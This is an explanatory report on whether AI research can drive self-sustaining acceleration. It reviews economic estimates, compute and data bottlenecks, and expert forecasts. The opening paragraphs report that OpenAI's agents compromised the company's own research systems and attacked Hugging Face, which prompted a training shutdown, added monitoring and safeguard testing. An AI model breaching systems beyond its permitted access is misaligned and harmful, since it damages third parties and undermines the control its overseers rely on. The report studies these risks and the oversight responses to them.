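In the summer of 2026, safety concerns slowed OpenAI's research. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The same agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the remaining work on its new Astra models involved testing the improved safeguards.

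On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17%. That increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions slowed work on the most capable models, but researchers quickly found other uses for the chips.

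OpenAI used the two-week pause to make its research systems more secure, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. Some work resumed under tighter controls, while other work stayed on hold. It also began requiring stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

These interruptions required people to decide how much risk was acceptable and whether the safeguards were good enough. A shortage of research labour did not cause the interruptions, and a thousand more AI researchers could have ended them only by making the systems safer. Agents could help test safeguards, but managers would need a reason to trust the results.

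*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for a slowdown. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees.

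In its prospectus, Anthropic says it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. It also warns that the data it uses to measure its pace arrive late, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it has happened.

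## Estimates of whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

AI can speed up AI research without causing a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed. On the available data, the feedback from AI to AI research is probably still too weak for this, though it is getting stronger. For a case where AI does all AI research, most central estimates put the feedback slightly above the level needed, but the margins of error are wide.

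### The strength of the feedback today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the feedback into three links. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

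r × x × e > 1

- r is the return to research, as before, with progress measured by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms are twice as efficient if they need half the computing power to train an equally capable model.
- x is the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on the index.
- e measures how much better algorithms raise a model's score. At their value of 6.5, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

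They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and chips that AI companies use for research. They estimated e by comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.

With these values, 1 × x × 6.5 exceeds one if x is above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by about 15%.

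Nobody has measured x directly. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. They combined the 16-point difference with the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. Spread evenly, that gain is about 9% a point, so the product of the three responses is roughly 0.56.

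Suppose someone finds a way to make algorithms 10% more efficient. The next models gain 0.6 points, which adds about 5.5% to research effort and eventually makes algorithms another 5.5% more efficient. The next two rounds add about 3% and 1.7%, and the total gain levels off at around 24%, more than double the original improvement.

AI progress can therefore speed up a lot without sustaining its own acceleration. If companies keep adding researchers and chips at a steady rate, a product of 0.56 eventually makes progress about 2.3 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.56)), and progress then stays at that speed. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI has made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. A product of about 0.4 would eventually produce that speedup, so the actual product would be somewhat higher if the full effect has not yet arrived.

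### Inputs that could change the answer

In a research note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They consider the most uncertain link to be the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Research effort also depends on computing power, so it rises less than people's output does. If the true gain was twofold, the product falls to 0.28. The fourfold figure and the 16 points also refer to different models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 respectively.

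An average can understate the effect of the newest models. If, hypothetically, research output doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9% a point, but the last four points would have added 19% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising in this way, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used by AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

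The return to research is uncertain too. Some estimates of efficiency growth are close to threefold a year, but one that covers every stage of model development is tenfold. With tenfold growth and the same research effort, r would be 2.1 and the product about 1.2, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Research effort has probably also grown faster, though, since companies began using coding agents heavily, and that would lower r. The calculation helps identify what to measure, but it's weak evidence that companies are safely below the threshold.

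### Returns to research after full automation

If AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if r were above one. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. It measures research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield. The table compares two of these estimates with others, including those in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which collects most of the figures in the table.

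| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort, because the result depends on which neighbouring fields the count includes. Ho and Whitfill say the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and argue that experiments are the best way to improve them.

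*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimates to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of advances into months or less, not as infinite capability.

Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. The efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

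A λ of 1.40 is a weak point in this calculation. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should limit the speedup to twofold or less. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the growth of computing power over the same years. If λ is 0.75 and r stays at 1.4, progress takes about two and a half years to become ten times as fast. Software would also have to improve about 60,000-fold by then, instead of about 370-fold, so it would be more likely to reach a limit first.

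Chan and colleagues also left out the sudden increase in research effort that full automation could bring, which would make progress faster than in their calculation, which starts at today's pace. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. This would supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate depends on expert-level systems costing no more to run than current ones.

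The tenfold figure covers software only. Forethought's simulation assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. If that is right, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its current pace if the supply of chips stopped growing. Software progress at ten times today's rate would make overall progress about five times as fast.

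### Why the two results are compatible

The product of 0.56 describes companies in which people still do much of the research, while the 17-month projection starts when AI does all of it. Under full automation, research effort doubles whenever the software's efficiency doubles, so the two responses that now multiply to 0.56 would multiply to one, and the whole product would equal r. Progress would then accelerate with Chan and colleagues' r of 1.4 and continue at a constant rate with Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1.

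Chan and colleagues accept that current productivity gains are below the threshold and think gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

Tadepalli models the transition from partial to full automation. His starting point is that many weak researchers cannot always replace a strong one. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

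Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest, as weak links do in the wider economy. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Each has its own version of r, and progress sustains its acceleration only if both are above one.

His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the published evidence. The rate at which AI models become cheaper to run accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all his other inputs combined.

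The capability figure may be too high. Tadepalli based it on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. At that rate, software and hardware improvements together would automate more than 90% of the remaining work every year. But METR's tasks may be a poor guide to how people at AI companies divide their time, and work that requires judgement may be hard to automate even if people can do it quickly.

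### Computing power for experiments

These estimates of r leave out the computing power that researchers need to test ideas. A million AI researchers could do a lot with a fixed stock of chips if careful thought can replace experiments, but otherwise most would wait for their turn to use the chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and σ should be high if the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which means that researchers can readily make up for scarce computing power. The usual condition for self-sustaining acceleration,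 r above one, would then apply.

Another version of the estimate counts experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of units of computing power. The largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at that scale became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. In this version, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and software could accelerate on fixed hardware only if ideas became easier to find as technology improved. But if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

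The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures on computing power for research. They assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so it may largely determine the second result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

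Even if σ is below one, progress could speed up considerably before limited computing power stops the acceleration. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which σ is about 0.83, so unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With σ at 0.5 and equal weight on researchers and computing power, they would make it at most twice as fast. A modest change in σ, whose value is unknown, therefore changes the estimate greatly.

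In a discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader objected that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive evidence against a very low σ for raw computing power, but less persuasive for large experiments.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* offers another reason for optimism about the pace of research. Better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them. This does not help if experiments must be nearly as large as the best models, because companies would use the same algorithms to train more powerful models, and experiments would have to grow with them. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might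 improve these predictions. Nobody yet knows how small a useful experiment can be.

### Algorithms that depend on scale

Past software progress may also have depended on larger training runs. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from small models. Together, the improvements they tested increased training efficiency less than tenfold. Adding other improvements from the literature brought the total gain on small models to less than 100-fold.

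Most of the remainder came from changes that help large models more than small ones. One was the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they required better performance, and they estimated that it was 77-fold at the scale of training in 2017. Developers also learned to balance model size against the amount of training data, which matters more in large training runs. These two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

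These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the figures for large models are extrapolations. The main finding is still a serious problem for estimates of r, because if companies got much of their algorithmic progress by using existing ideas at larger scale, researchers alone produced less of it than the usual figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues' work implies annual efficiency growth of about 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that these rates would lower r from 1 to about 0.4 and 0.8, respectively.

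A company with a fixed stock of chips could still look for algorithms that work best at its current scale, rather than going back to small models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. University laboratories, which have fewer chips, already put some effort into making small training runs more efficient. AI researchers with limited computing power might do the same, but past data cannot show how well that would work.

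### Data and the length of training runs

AI models also need data, and the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current pace of progress after 2028, according to a forecast cited by Chan and colleagues. In mathematics and programming, companies can replace some of this text by letting a model attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. AI research has many such checks, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster, but a model learning biology may have to wait for laboratory results.

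A large training run can last three months or more, even if the company has enough chips and data. When progress in Chan and colleagues' projection reaches ten times today's pace, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks, or six to seven times during a three-month run. Companies could keep up this pace only by improving models they had already trained, shortening the runs, or making a very large advance with each new model.

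The usual equations treat feedback as continuous, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a company has to finish one improvement before it can use it to make the next. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If every round takes at least three months, a company can complete at most four in a year, and four finite improvements cannot produce infinite capability.

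Infinite capability in finite time requires infinitely many rounds, so the generation time has to shrink toward zero quickly enough. Rounds of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on would all finish within two years. If the rounds instead took 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (a year divided by the round number), they would never all finish. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that companies could make the generation time arbitrarily short.

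Progress could still be extremely fast. If four quarterly rounds improved a system by successive factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, it would be more than 30,000 times as good at the end of the year. Ord's argument is therefore strong against an intelligence explosion in the strict economic sense, but much weaker against an acceleration large enough to matter.

### Faster AI research without a faster economy

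AI research could speed up before the wider economy does, partly because other sectors are slow to adopt AI. AI systems could also become good at finding better algorithms without being good at nursing, law or construction. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities count toward their threshold for algorithms. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the threshold similarly depends on the strength of the feedback, not on a particular level of intelligence.

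Software, mathematics and some computational chemistry could advance quickly because computers can check the results, while work with slow or unclear feedback could lag far behind. A better AI researcher might eventually find algorithms that learn new kinds of work from very few examples, and progress would then spread to the rest of the economy. Until then, research benchmark scores could rise steeply while national productivity hardly changed.

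The feedback might also be too narrow to last. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one stage 100 times as efficient, the total falls by only about half, and further work on that stage barely reduces it. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. Some programs also have little room for improvement, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

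A METR experiment with a small language model suggests that AI agents can run out of useful ideas. The agents at first found cheap ways to speed up the model's training, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, but they could keep finding more. The agents' results come from a single run, so newer agents or a different task could easily produce a different result.

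AI companies can also buy more chips without a booming economy, because their revenue has grown quickly and investors who expect more growth finance much of their spending. This money adds another feedback loop, which the estimates that hold computing power fixed leave out. Disappointing profits or politics could interrupt it. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

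### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) whether growth in effective computing power would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

These forecasts now look low. If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index keep rising in step with each doubling of effective computing power, the 1.9-fold acceleration METR later measured at Anthropic is nearly halfway from the old pace to triple that pace. But METR's result covers only one company and does not show that the acceleration will continue.

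Other predictions concern the automation of research. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend in METR's time horizon to predict that AI will complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, though they call such extrapolations tentative. Both predictions could come true without a self-sustaining acceleration if r is below one.
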